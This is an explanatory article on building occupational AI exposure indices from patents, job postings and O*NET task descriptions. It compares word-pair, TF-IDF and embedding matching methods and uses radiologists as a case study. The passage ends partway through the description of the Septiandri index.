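# Measuring AI progress from the text of patents and job postings

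## What patents, job postings and job descriptions can say about AI

An AI exposure index is a set of scores, usually one per occupation, that estimates how relevant AI is to the work people do. Some researchers compute these scores by having a program find overlaps between descriptions of AI technology, mostly patents, and job descriptions. An occupation whose tasks resemble many AI patents gets a high score. Other researchers use job postings, in which employers list the skills they want.

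Exposure here means how closely a technology resembles, or how much it could help with, an occupation's tasks. It does not mean job loss, because two occupations can be equally exposed while AI reduces the work in one and increases it in the other.

### Three kinds of text

A patent is a government-granted right to stop others from using an invention for a limited time, given in return for a public description of how the invention works. Its title is a few words long, and its abstract is a paragraph. Its numbered claims define what the owner can stop others from doing, and lawyers tend to draft them as broadly as the patent office will allow. Patent offices also assign codes that classify inventions by technical field, such as G06N, which covers neural networks and other kinds of machine learning. Researchers use these codes, or keywords, to identify AI patents, then choose which part of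 the text to compare with jobs. *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2023) uses the abstract as well as the title because the abstract is more likely to mention what the invention is for.

Researchers also have to choose which date to use for a patent. An inventor files an application, and the patent office publishes it, usually eighteen months later. The office then grants a patent if its examiners find the invention new and non-obvious. The first filing date is closest to the inventive work, but outsiders normally cannot read the application until it is published.

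A job posting has a title, an employer, a place, a date and a free-text description of duties and requirements. It follows no common standard. Employers copy old advertisements, list skills they would like but don't require, and sometimes hire several people from one posting or nobody. Still, a posting is evidence of what an employer is looking for at the time, which a patent can't provide.

The job descriptions mostly come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O\*NET's staff break each occupation into tasks, each a written statement of something workers do. Workers and occupational experts rate the tasks for importance, relevance and frequency. The frequency scale, given in O\*NET's *Task Categories*, has seven steps from "Yearly or less" to "Hourly or more". O\*NET's *Task Ratings* gives these ratings for 911 occupations, and an index-builder can use them to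 give hourly tasks more weight than yearly ones. According to O\*NET's *What's New?*, the August 2026 release included new task ratings for 205 occupations, so most of the others still have older ratings. O\*NET's staff also use job postings. For one recent release, O\*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* lists 172 "Hot Technologies" that they drew from employers' advertisements.

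The level of detail in a job description matters a good deal when matching patents to jobs. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a broad O\*NET activity, "Execute sales or other financial transactions", that covers both casino cashiers and online merchants. The cashier's tasks include cashing checks for patrons, while the merchant's include e-mailing purchase confirmations. A program that compared patents with the broad activity would give both workers the same match, even though the cashier has to work in person.

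### What an overlap establishes

Patent-text indices estimate an occupation's exposure to AI from the overlap between patents and descriptions of the occupation's tasks. For example, a patent titled "Method for diagnosing diseases" overlaps with the doctor's task "interpret tests to diagnose patient's condition", so it adds to doctors' exposure. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (Webb, 2019) scores this overlap by counting the word pairs that patents and tasks share. Later researchers, including Septiandri and colleagues, compare the meaning of whole passages instead.

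A match of this kind is evidence of inventive effort, because someone thought a method for a similar problem was worth the cost of a patent application. Claims about capability, observed use and effects on jobs are stronger, and each needs its own evidence. Capability is what an AI system can do when tested on the task, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Observed use is what people are on record as doing with AI. Effects on jobs are changes in employment, wages or hours that AI has caused. An occupation can rank high on one of these and low on another.

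Radiologists, the physicians who interpret medical images, make a good test case because people have studied them from all four sides.

To measure inventive effort, Septiandri and colleagues compared O\*NET's task statements with 24,758 AI patents filed in the United States between 2015 and 2022. They counted a task as affected if its similarity to the closest patent exceeded a cut-off. Seven of the 17 radiologist tasks did, giving radiologists a score of 7/17 = 0.41 and sixteenth place among the occupations they ranked. The closest match was between the task "Perform or interpret the outcomes of diagnostic imaging procedures" and a patent on "integrating tomographic image reconstruction and radiomics using neural networks". Reconstruction means building a cross-sectional picture from a scanner's raw data, and radiomics means extracting numbers from such pictures. Both are close to what a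 radiologist does, but neither is quite the same as reading the scan and naming the disease.

AI models have quickly become better at diagnosing difficult radiology cases. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, published in September 2025, is a benchmark of 50 such cases. Board-certified radiologists made the right diagnosis 83% of the time, trainees 45%, and the best of five AI models, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, reported 51% for Google's new model. The same laboratory, at Ashoka University in India, released a revised test in August 2026, with 200 cases and a scoring rule that takes confidence into account and allows "I don't know" as an answer. On that test, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*,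 the human experts scored 988.7 of 2,000 possible points and the best of 16 models scored 758. The scoring rules differ, so scores on the two tests can't be compared directly, but radiologists led on both. Both tests gave hard cases to general-purpose models, so the results are weak evidence of how AI performs on routine scans or how specialized medical software performs.

Evidence on use suggests that AI helps in narrower ways. Radiologists interviewed for the CNN report *This job has become the ultimate case study* (Eadicicco, 2026) use AI to decide which scans to look at first, sharpen images and help summarize reports, but they still make the diagnoses. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices, 1,041 of them for radiology. Approval permits the sale of a device but doesn't show that any hospital uses it.

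Records of chatbot use give a different impression. Radiologists are at about the 47th percentile of occupations on a Microsoft score based on conversations with its chatbot, according to Singulariki, an unofficial site that republishes public datasets with rounded figures. Chatbot logs would not capture software that runs inside a scanner or a hospital's image archive, as much of radiology's AI does, so radiologists could score in the middle and still use AI heavily.

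Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He expected the profession to shrink, but it has not. WorldatWork reports that the US government projects 29,000 radiologists in 2034, about 3% more than in 2024 and in line with average growth for all occupations. (Eadicicco's figure of 5% is for radiology more broadly.) In *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, a commentary in Fortune, O'Donnell and Jones (2026) say the San Francisco Bay Area is short 600 imaging technicians. Technicians run the scanners and are a separate occupation, but one of their specialties, magnetic resonance imaging technologist, ranks even higher than radiologist in Septiandri's list. It is fifth, with 12 of 23 tasks matched.

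This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because projections are only forecasts and nobody can observe how many radiologists there would be without AI. Cheaper or faster scans may also have raised demand for the people who read them, as Jack Karsten of Georgetown University suggested to CNN. Still, the patent score of 0.41 correctly indicated where inventors were active, though reading it as a forecast of layoffs would have been wrong so far.

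The gap between exposure and use has ordinary causes. In *AI and jobs*, a review of this literature, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) object that the prevailing exposure measures assess whether AI could do a task but leave out the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine whether and how fast people adopt it. Legal requirements can slow adoption in radiology, where one engineering professor told CNN that developing, clinically testing and getting approval for a new tool could take around eight years. Office work has no medical regulator, but several clerical occupations still rank high on exposure and low on current use of AI, according to a Brookings review of early research on AI and the labor market.

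### Two indices that rest on judgement

Instead of using patents, many researchers ask people or language models to judge how much AI could help with a job. Two of the resulting indices need defining here because they often appear as alternatives to patent-based measures and as benchmarks.

The older one is the AI Occupational Exposure index, or AIOE. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, describe its construction. They start from ten applications of AI, among them image recognition, translation, speech recognition and real-time video games, and from the 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension or arm-hand steadiness, with which O\*NET characterizes every occupation. Crowd workers rated how closely each application relates to each ability. Adding up an ability's ten ratings gives its exposure, A. The score of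 an occupation is then a weighted average over abilities:

AIOE = sum of (A × L × I) ÷ sum of (L × I)

where L is the prevalence of the ability in that occupation and I its importance, both from O\*NET. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a job draws on only two abilities: near vision, with A = 6 and L × I = 12, and arm-hand steadiness, with A = 2 and L × I = 4. Its score is (72 + 8) ÷ 16 = 5. The authors chose the word "exposure" so as not to prejudge whether AI would replace the worker or assist them.

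The original index gives all ten applications equal weight. After ChatGPT appeared, Felten and colleagues made a second version that counts only language modeling. Telemarketers replaced genetic counselors in first place, but across all occupations the new scores correlated with the old at 0.979. This suggests that the scores depend mostly on how far a job draws on mental rather than physical abilities, and much less on which kind of AI is improving, so the index may be of little use for tracking particular advances in AI. Septiandri and colleagues raise the related objection that abilities are coarse units. "Information ordering", for example, covers both designing a database and alphabetizing files.

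Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, assessed individual tasks. Their rubric sorts each task into one of four classes, based on whether a large language model could at least halve the time a worker needs for it with no loss of quality. Three summary scores count the classes differently.

| Class | Judgement about the task | Credit in α | Credit in β | Credit in ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
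| E0 | The model saves little or no time, or lowers quality | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E1 | The model alone, through a chat window, could halve the time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E2 | Halving the time would take extra software built on the model | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| E3 | Halving the time would take image capabilities | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

An occupation's score is the average credit of its tasks, with the tasks that O\*NET marks as core counting double. The paper mostly reports β, which gives half credit for tasks that need further investment. For radiologists, Singulariki gives the three scores as about 0, 0.5 and 1, which means that a chatbot alone would halve the time for practically none of their tasks, and a chatbot with the right software around it would do so for practically all. The β of 0.5 is close to the 0.41 from patents only by coincidence, because β gives nearly every task half a point, while the patent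 score means that two-fifths of the tasks have a close patent.

Eloundou and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 apply the rubric. They acknowledge that its 50% threshold is "somewhat arbitrary" and that their annotators knew language models well but not the occupations they were judging. The biggest difficulty since then has been the age of the scores. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) describe the published scores as a fixed snapshot of what a model could do in early 2023, which policy analysts still use as though it were current. They also cite a replication in which three newer models applied the same rubric and differed 3.6-fold in the average exposure they assigned.

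Both indexes are still in use. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a November paper on working conditions, combines AIOE and the Eloundou scores for 781 occupations. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), also from November, attempts to build an index that others can re-estimate. It keeps the labels E0 to E3, but in one version the model that assigns them also receives recent news about AI.

### Who wants such scores

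Economists want text-based measures because a technology's net effect on work is hard to predict from theory. Liu and Papanikolaou (2025) note that even a labor-saving technology replaces workers in some tasks while raising productivity in others, which may also raise demand. They add that systematic long-run evidence is scarce. Patents help because they cover earlier waves of automation, so researchers can study what happened to occupations that matched robot or software patents decades ago.

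Detailed official data on how workers use AI do not yet exist, as Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* explains, so public agencies want exposure scores to fill the gap. California's Employment Development Department helped create a tracker that sorts unemployment insurance claims by exposure to AI. Claims rose among highly exposed workers who were also highly educated, lived near jobs in San Francisco or worked in technology. The tracker's creators warn that other economic forces could produce the same pattern. Equitable Growth calls exposure scores "conjecture" rather than measurement.

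Patents and job postings appeal to people who follow AI from outside the companies that build it. Companies choose which test results to release, whereas most patent applications become public by law and job postings are written to attract readers. Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt* credits Webb's method with showing, in "precise, objective terms", what AI can do at work or may soon be able to do. The method is objective in the sense that a program applies the same rule to every patent. But patents reflect inventive effort, and it is an assumption that this effort indicates capability. An outsider who wants to use patents to gauge AI progress has to show that patents cluster around a task before AI systems become good at it, and roughly how long before. A single score for a single period, such as radiologists' 0.41 for 2015 to 2022, cannot show that.

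## Selecting AI patents and matching them to job tasks by shared words

Anyone who builds a patent-text index has to decide which patents count as AI and what counts as a match between a patent and a job task. Michael Webb, then an economist at Stanford University, used search terms to select patents and matched them to tasks by shared word pairs. He posted his working paper in November 2019 and revised it in January 2020, and later researchers have borrowed from his procedure or tried to correct it. The procedure is simple enough to follow by hand, which makes it easier to see how an early decision affects an occupation's score.

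### Choosing the AI patents

Webb searched for patents that mention machine-learning methods, such as neural networks. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The search found 16,400 patents, according to Brookings. He put patents for conventional software and industrial robots in separate sets so that he could compare AI with earlier kinds of automation.

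A list of search terms is easy to check and rerun, but someone has to choose the terms, and the search misses patents that don't use them. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this choice matters by applying four definitions of an AI patent to all the patents that the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) granted between 1990 and 2019.

The keyword definition uses more than 40 terms from a 2018 study by Cockburn and colleagues. A patent counts as AI if any of them appears in its title, abstract, claims or description. The terms range from specific ones, such as "deep learning", to loose ones, such as "decision making" and "sensor network". "Machine learning", "neural network", "robot" and "pattern recognition" account for most of the matches. This definition picks up whatever is fashionable, including robots, which Webb kept separate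 from AI. It misses any branch of AI whose terms the researcher forgot or nobody had coined yet.

Under the citation definition, a patent counts if it cites at least one scientific paper in the field of artificial intelligence. This includes inventions that build on AI research without using its vocabulary, many of them in biotechnology. Drug makers own 17% of the patents selected this way, compared with about 1% under each of the other definitions. The drawback is that only about a third of the US patents granted in 2019 cite any scientific paper, so the other two-thirds cannot qualify even if they describe AI.

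The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and trademarks, combines keywords with the technical codes that patent offices assign to find AI patents. Patent experts checked its method. The codes help exclude patents that use an AI term only in passing, but they also narrow the search. 95% of the patents it finds are in the "Physics" section of the classification, because WIPO's rules filter for that section. Patent offices also keep revising the codes, and Hötte and colleagues found that the AI-related ones change especially often.

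Economists at the USPTO instead trained a machine-learning model to recognize AI patents. They gave it examples of patents in eight areas, such as speech, vision and planning, along with random patents from outside those areas. The model then classified the rest from their abstracts, claims and citations. It can find patents that keyword searches would miss, including many that merely apply AI in some other product. It also labels far more patents as AI than the other three methods do, and Hötte and colleagues think it may overstate how widespread AI was.

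| Definition | AI patents, 1990–2019 | Growth, 2010–2019 | Share in "Performing operations" | Share in "Chemistry; metallurgy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 54,145 | 377% | 31% | 3% |
| Science citations | 178,004 | 91% | 5% | 16% |
| WIPO | 158,652 | 302% | 11% | 1% |
| USPTO | 595,047 | 107% | 4% | 1% |

Depending on the definition, AI made up 3% to 17% of the US patents granted in 2019. About 732,000 patents over the thirty years met at least one of the four definitions, but only 10,062 of them, or 1.4%, met all four.

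Some of that disagreement comes from the small size of the keyword set. Even if every patent in it had also appeared in the other three sets, all four would have agreed on only 7.4% of the total. But fewer than one in five keyword patents appeared in all the others, so the definitions differ in substance as well as in breadth. Pairs of sets also overlapped little, sharing at most about 20% of their combined patents.

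Under every definition, AI's share of US patents was 1% to 2% in the 1990s and rose afterwards, and IBM, Microsoft and Google are among the top five owners. But the keyword and WIPO sets show AI patenting speeding up in the 2010s, while the citation and USPTO sets suggest a relative slowdown. Hötte and colleagues advise researchers to use several definitions before drawing conclusions. They suggest keywords or WIPO's method for studying AI as a technology with uses across the economy, the USPTO's method for AI's spread into other products, and citations for AI's links to research.

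Hötte and colleagues did not calculate occupational scores, but their figures suggest that the scores would depend on how the patents are selected. Nearly a third of the keyword patents fall under "Performing operations", a section that includes shaping, handling and transporting things, compared with 4% of the USPTO set. An index built on the keyword patents would therefore probably give machine operators and warehouse workers higher scores than one built on the USPTO set. An index built on citations would probably raise chemists' scores.

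These data also stop in 2019, before ChatGPT. When Hötte and colleagues asked several chatbots in July 2025 for keywords that would identify current AI patents, the lists still centered on machine learning but added terms for hardware and for AI built into devices. Webb's list of terms would therefore need updating today, and each update makes the new scores harder to compare with the old.

### From patent titles to an occupation's score

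After selecting the patents, Webb used only their titles to match them to job tasks. A title usually states an invention's main purpose in a few words, while the abstract and claims also describe its parts and intermediate steps. A claim might mention storing a value or receiving a signal, and a program that counted those phrases would link the patent to unrelated clerical work. Longer text mostly adds irrelevant pairs to a method that counts word pairs, but it gives a comparison of meaning more context, so Septiandri and colleagues could use the abstract as well.

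Next, a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, extracts each verb with its object. In the earlier doctor example, the patent title "Method for diagnosing diseases" gives the pair (diagnose, disease). The task of interpreting tests to diagnose a patient's condition gives (interpret, test) and (diagnose, condition), so the two texts have no pair in common.

Webb dealt with this by replacing each noun with a broader category from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. The top category, "entity", is level 0. Below it are "abstraction" at level 1, "attribute" at level 2 and "state" at level 3, the level Webb used. "Condition" is a kind of state, and "disease", several levels further down, is a kind of condition. Both nouns therefore become "state", so the two pairs are identical and the patent matches the task.

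Higher-numbered levels have more specific categories but cover fewer words. At level 2, diseases would share a category with colors and shapes, since all are attributes, and the matches would mean very little. At level 5, "disease" would fall under the more precise "physical condition", but "condition" is itself at level 4, so it would have no category and the doctor's task would lose its match. Level 3 is a compromise, but it still produces odd matches. Employment is also a "state" in WordNet, so a patent for predicting disease would match an economist's task of predicting employment.

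Webb then counted how often each pair appears in the titles of AI patents. Because the number of patents varies from one technology to another, he used relative frequency:

relative frequency of a pair = number of times the pair appears in AI patent titles ÷ number of times all pairs appear in AI patent titles

Brookings reports 8,000 pairs in Webb's AI patents. If that figure includes repeats, a pair that appears 40 times has a relative frequency of 40 ÷ 8,000 = 0.5%.

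An occupation's exposure is the average relative frequency of the pairs in its tasks, with more weight on the tasks that matter more:

exposure = sum over tasks of (w × sum of the relative frequencies of the task's pairs) ÷ sum over tasks of (w × number of pairs in the task)

Here w is the task's weight, which combines its frequency, importance and relevance ratings in O\*NET. Dividing by the number of pairs keeps an occupation from scoring higher just because O\*NET describes its tasks at greater length.

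Webb's example is the precision agriculture technician, who uses sensors, satellite positioning and maps to help farmers manage their fields. One of the technician's tasks in O\*NET is to analyze geospatial data to determine the implications of soil, terrain or weather for farming, which gives the pairs (analyze, data) and (determine, implication). Another is to maintain records, which gives (maintain, record).

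The calculation is easiest to see with invented numbers for these two tasks. Suppose the data task has a weight of 0.05 and the records task 0.04. Suppose also that pairs like (analyze, data) make up 0.6% of the pairs in AI titles, pairs like (determine, implication) make up 0.3%, and nothing like (maintain, record) appears at all. Webb multiplies his scores by 100, so these frequencies become 0.6, 0.3 and 0:

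| Task | w | Pairs | Sum of frequencies × 100 | w × sum | w × number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyze geospatial data | 0.05 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.10 |
| Maintain records | 0.04 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Total | | | | 0.045 | 0.14 |

The score for the two tasks together is 0.045 ÷ 0.14, or about 0.32. Webb's table lists six of the technician's tasks, which together score about 0.244 using his figures. The occupation's full score uses all 22 tasks. A score of 0.244 is small because it is a percentage of all the pairs in AI titles, which cover everything that inventors use AI for. It corresponds to about 20 of the 8,000 pairs. The score is useful only when compared with those of other occupations.

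Because the score uses relative frequency, it measures where AI inventors direct their efforts but not how much effort they make. If inventors filed twice as many AI patents next year with the same mix of titles, every count and the total would double, and no occupation's score would change. This is fine for comparing occupations at one time, which was Webb's purpose, but measuring the pace of AI development would also require accounting for the number of patents.

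### What the method found for AI

The most common pairs suggest what inventors wanted AI to do in the 2010s. Brookings lists the 69 pairs formed with the most frequent verbs. Many involve perception, such as (recognize, face) and (detect, abnormality). Others involve controlling systems, such as (control, traffic), (control, emission) and (control, process), or making judgements, such as (determine, risk), (classify, pattern) and (predict, prognosis).

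The occupations at the top of Webb's ranking follow that pattern. They include clinical laboratory technicians, chemical engineers, optometrists, power plant operators and dispatchers, whose work involves examining samples, diagnosing problems or keeping a process under control. Animal caretakers, food preparation workers, mail carriers, college instructors and performers are near the bottom. Webb noted that the less-skilled jobs with high scores were often production jobs involving inspection and quality control.

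Webb ranked occupations by skill, using wages as a proxy, and found that exposure to AI rose through most of the range, peaked near the ninetieth percentile and then declined. This was the paper's most striking descriptive result, because people had come to think automation mainly threatened routine work. Exposure to robots was highest in low-skilled occupations and exposure to software in middle-skilled ones. Webb also estimated how robot and software exposure related to changes in employment and wages, and used the results to forecast AI's effects, which is a separate claim that needs more evidence.

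Brookings's explanation for the pattern is that many AI patents are about predicting something under uncertainty, and well-paid workers do a lot of that. In its analysis, financial managers, programmers, market research specialists and management analysts are among the most affected. Brookings also argues that patents have more predictive value than experts' opinions, because applicants have to pay to file them. But this method uses only the wording of patent titles, and a filing fee doesn't make that wording a reliable guide to which workers an invention affects.

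None of the verbs that Brookings discusses relate to writing prose or computer code, the uses for which chatbots later became best known. Programmers still scored as exposed, but because their tasks share word pairs about data and prediction with the patents. This is a reason to be cautious about treating office workers' high scores as foresight, since an index can pick the right occupations based on a different kind of AI from the one that eventually affects them.

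### Matching tasks to patent classes

Montobbio, Staccioli and colleagues (2021), in *Labour-Saving Automation and Occupational Exposure*, thought the patent titles Webb used were a poor guide to what a machine does, and that isolated verb-noun pairs would create many false matches. They also objected that his method doesn't separate technologies that replace workers from those that help them. Their alternative still relies on shared words, but it uses different text and fewer inventions.

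They started with applications for robot patents at the USPTO from 2009 to 2018. In earlier work they had searched these applications for text that explicitly describes saving labor, and identified the technical codes that such patents carry. The new index uses the official definitions of these codes instead of the wording of individual patents. There are 671 codes at the level of detail they chose, and each definition briefly describes a type of technology. They compared each definition with all 19,231 tasks in O\*NET, for a total of 12,904,001 comparisons.

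For each comparison, a program strips out common words such as "the", reduces the rest to their stems, and lists which stems appear. Every word gets a weight that depends on its rarity:

weight of a word = log(number of texts in the collection ÷ number of texts that contain the word)

A word that appears in nearly every text therefore counts for almost nothing, while a rare one counts for a lot. The program then calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists of weights, x for the definition and y for the task:

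similarity = sum of (x × y) ÷ (√(sum of x²) × √(sum of y²))

The similarity is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if their weighted words are identical. For example, a definition might be reduced to the words transport, storage, device, conveyor and load, and a task to load, material, conveyor, device and tool. In this example, the invented weights are 3 for "conveyor", 1 for "device" and 2 for every other word. The squared weights of the shared words are 9 for "conveyor", 4 for "load" and 1 for "device", which add up to 14. The squared weights of all the words in each text add up to 22, so the similarity is 14 ÷ 22, or about 0.64.

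Montobbio and colleagues then multiplied each code's similarity to a task by the number of times the code appears in the labor-saving patents, and summed the results over all the codes to get the task's score. To score occupations, they gave each task that O\*NET marks as core a weight of two-thirds, and each supplemental task one-third, with both weights divided by the number of tasks in the occupation. These weights don't add up to the same total in every occupation. If all tasks had the same score, an occupation with only core tasks would score a third higher than one in which half the tasks were supplemental, purely because of the weighting.

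The highest-scoring results look sensible. The top task is loading materials and products into machines or onto conveyors, and the top occupations are industrial truck and tractor operators, machinery maintenance workers, machine feeders and hand packers. Amazon and UPS are among the leading owners of the labor-saving patents, which fits the emphasis on warehouse work.

Matches further down the list are less convincing. On a scale where the top task scores 1, "Provide information about community health and social resources" scores 0.83, the same as operating industrial trucks at a loading dock, and coordinating line voltages with system operators scores 0.84. Auto damage appraisers, who inspect cars for insurers, rank seventeenth among all occupations. These weak matches probably occur because words such as "information" appear in the definitions of codes that many robot patents carry, so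 the similarities add up even when no robot does the task.

At least one of the fifteen tasks that Montobbio and colleagues score highest looks plainly mismatched. They read the rarity of high scores as a sign that false matches are few, but the few high scores could still be wrong. The same problem may affect their ranking of industries, in which health care and social assistance come second, with a score of 0.39 to manufacturing's 1. They see this as a warning that inventors are targeting work that people should keep doing. To judge that, we would need to know how much of the score comes from lifting and moving things in hospitals and how much from tasks like the one about community health.

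They also estimate that 8.6% of US employees, about 12.6 million people, are at risk of replacement. This counts everyone in the tenth of occupations most similar to the patents. Every ranking has a top tenth, so the method would produce such a figure even if the robots could do none of the work. The figure is better read as the number of people in those occupations than as the number at risk.

Occupations with higher scores tended to have lower pay in 2019, and slower growth in pay and employment between 1999 and 2019. The patents date from 2009 onward, so they can't have caused changes in the first half of that period. Transportation and material moving is one exception. It is highly exposed, but its employment grew, which Montobbio and colleagues attribute mainly to demand.

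In a robustness check, Montobbio and colleagues replaced the definitions of the patents' codes with the patents' full text, and the method picked out robotics engineers and robotics technicians instead of packers and truck operators. A full patent explains how to design, build and install a machine, so its text resembles descriptions of the jobs of people who do that work, while a code's definition mostly describes what the machine is for. They conclude that definitions identify the workers whom robots could replace, and full texts the workers who benefit from them. This interpretation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is that the two lists of occupations look right. The check does show that a measure of exposure can identify opposite groups of workers depending on which part of a patent the researcher uses.

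### Where shared words mislead

The most obvious weakness of word matching is that it misses synonyms. Webb's categories group nouns but not verbs, so a patent for identifying a disease doesn't match a task about diagnosing one. In Septiandri's index, the closest match for radiologists pairs the task of performing or interpreting the outcomes of diagnostic imaging with a patent on integrating image reconstruction and radiomics. Webb's method would reduce the task to something like (perform, outcome) and (interpret, outcome), and the patent's title to (integrate, reconstruction) and (integrate, radiomics). The verbs differ, so this patent would add nothing to radiologists' exposure. Embeddings, which represent the meaning of a whole passage as a list of numbers, were developed partly to solve this problem.

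The parser gets no pair from a title without a verb, such as "Neural network image classifier," so that patent adds nothing to the count. If the 8,000 pairs that Brookings reports include repeats, Webb's 16,400 patents yielded about one pair for every two patents, and at least half of the patents contributed none. Titles without verbs tend to describe devices rather than methods, so leaving them out may tilt the scores toward inventions that their owners present as processes.

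Ambiguous words cause the opposite error. In an AI patent, "recognize a speaker" means identifying who is talking by their voice, while in a manager's job tasks, "recognize an employee" means praising good work. WordNet classes both speakers and employees as persons, so the two pairs would become identical, and patents on voice recognition would raise managers' exposure scores. Similarly, "traffic" can mean cars, aircraft or data on a network, so a patent on routing data could raise a dispatcher's score.

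Even a pair with only one meaning leaves out the context of the original phrase. "Analyze geospatial data" becomes (analyze, data), which also fits the work of an accountant, a nurse or a sports scout, so the technician in Webb's example is matched to every AI patent on analyzing any kind of data. The pair (detect, defect) could come from a patent for a camera that replaces a factory inspector or for one that shows the inspector where to look. Montobbio and colleagues tried to separate these cases by choosing patents that mention saving labor, but this depends on inventors stating their aims openly and accurately.

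Some of these errors probably average out over thousands of tasks. Errors from differences in vocabulary are less likely to, because engineers and technicians use many of the same words as patent lawyers, while O\*NET describes teaching or caring for people in words that rarely appear in a patent. A chemical engineer's tasks will tend to share more pairs with patents of almost any kind than a teacher's will, so part of the gap between their AI scores may reflect how people write about the two jobs. One way to check would be to calculate the same scores from a random sample of patents unrelated to AI and see which occupations still score highest.

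## Matching patents to job tasks by similarity of meaning

Embeddings make it possible to match a patent to a task described in entirely different words. An embedding model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to turn a word or passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. "Diagnosing a disease" and "identifying an illness" would therefore get similar lists.

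The drawback is that the matches are harder to check. A reader can see that (diagnose, disease) and (diagnose, condition) match because both nouns are classed as states, but can't tell from a similarity of 0.83 why a patent and a task match.

### From two texts to one score

Indices of this kind mostly follow the same steps. Researchers embed every patent and every task, then calculate the cosine similarity of each patent with each task. They use the same formula as Montobbio and colleagues, with the numbers from the embeddings in place of word weights. They usually rescale each embedding so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1, which makes the similarity the sum of the products of corresponding numbers. Then they choose a cut-off above which a patent and a task are treated as a match, count or average the matches for each task, and combine the task results into a score for the occupation.

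Suppose a job at a clinic consists of interpreting scans, booking appointments and comforting anxious patients, and there are four patents to compare it with. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, none of which has a meaning of its own, but three invented numbers per text are enough to show the arithmetic. The similarity between interpreting scans and the patent on detecting tumors is 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.28 + 0 × 0 = 0.94.

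| Task | Detect tumors in scans (0.96, 0.28, 0) | Sharpen blurry scans (1, 0, 0) | Fill a clinic's calendar (0, 0.28, 0.96) | Predict factory machine failures (0.6, 0, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret scans (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Book appointments (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.17 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Comfort patients (0, 1, 0) | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 0.75, interpreting scans matches two patents, booking appointments matches one and comforting patients matches none. Some researchers look only at the closest patent for each task, so two of the three tasks count and the job scores 0.67. Others average the share of all patents that match each task, here 0.5, 0.25 and 0, which gives 0.25. Another patent on interpreting scans would leave the first score unchanged and raise the second to 0.27.

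The matches also depend on the cut-off. At 0.6, the patent on factory machines would count as a match for booking appointments, while at 0.95 the job would have no matches.

### Averaging the meanings of words

Early versions of the method embedded one word at a time. Seegmiller, Papanikolaou and Schmidt (2022), in *Measuring Document Similarity With Weighted Averages of Word Embeddings*, give the example of one document that contains the words "dog" and "cat" and another that contains "puppy" and "kitten". Counting shared words gives a similarity of 0. Their solution is to look up an embedding for each word and combine them:

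embedding of a document = sum over its words of (weight × embedding of the word)

weight = (number of times the word appears in the document ÷ number of words in the document) × rarity weight of the word

The rarity weight is the one Montobbio and colleagues used. Calculating it separately for patents and job descriptions keeps a word like "invention", which appears in nearly every patent, from influencing the result. Each word embedding is a ready-made list of 300 numbers that computer scientists derived from how often words occur near one another on web pages.

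Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues used this method to link patents to occupations in *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement* (2019, last revised 2022). They took the job descriptions from the 1991 edition of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, O\*NET's predecessor. In a related presentation, Kogan and colleagues measured innovation only by "breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones. This leaves out the many patents that changed little, but nobody can identify a breakthrough until there are later patents to compare it with.

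With the word-by-word method, Seegmiller and colleagues could compare about 10 million patents with 700 occupations in minutes. They estimated in 2022 that a model that takes context into account would need several months. But averaging ignores word order. Septiandri and colleagues point out that the method therefore treats "data entry and analysis" and "analysis of entry data" as alike, although they are different tasks.

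Because nearly all word embeddings are somewhat similar to one another, the method also finds some similarity between every patent and every job. Seegmiller and colleagues therefore suggest setting low similarities to zero. In one application, they kept only the top 20% and rescaled them to range from 0 to 1.

They also acknowledge that no objective standard exists for a correct match, so they inspected hundreds of the closest matches and found them sensible. They found that embedding similarity between occupations predicted which occupations workers move between slightly better than word counts did. This supports using embeddings to compare job descriptions with each other, but those share a source and a style. An exposure index depends on comparing job descriptions with patents, which is harder.

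### Whole passages and the closest patent

Septiandri and colleagues used Sentence-T5, a model that embeds a whole passage at once, so the embedding reflects context and word order. Its developers trained it on 2 billion question-and-answer pairs from online communities, then on pairs of sentences whose meanings people had compared. In the version published in 2024, Septiandri and colleagues started with 74,875 AI patents and kept the 24,758 that an official index classes as core AI applications. They compared each patent's title and abstract with 17,879 O\*NET tasks from 759 occupations. According to the paper's abstract, the patents were filed between 2015 and 2022, but according to its methods section, they were granted in those years, which matters for dating an advance.

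Their index, called AI Impact, uses the closest-patent rule:

similarity of a task = its highest cosine similarity with any AI patent

AI Impact of an occupation = number of its tasks with a similarity above the 90th percentile ÷ number of its tasks

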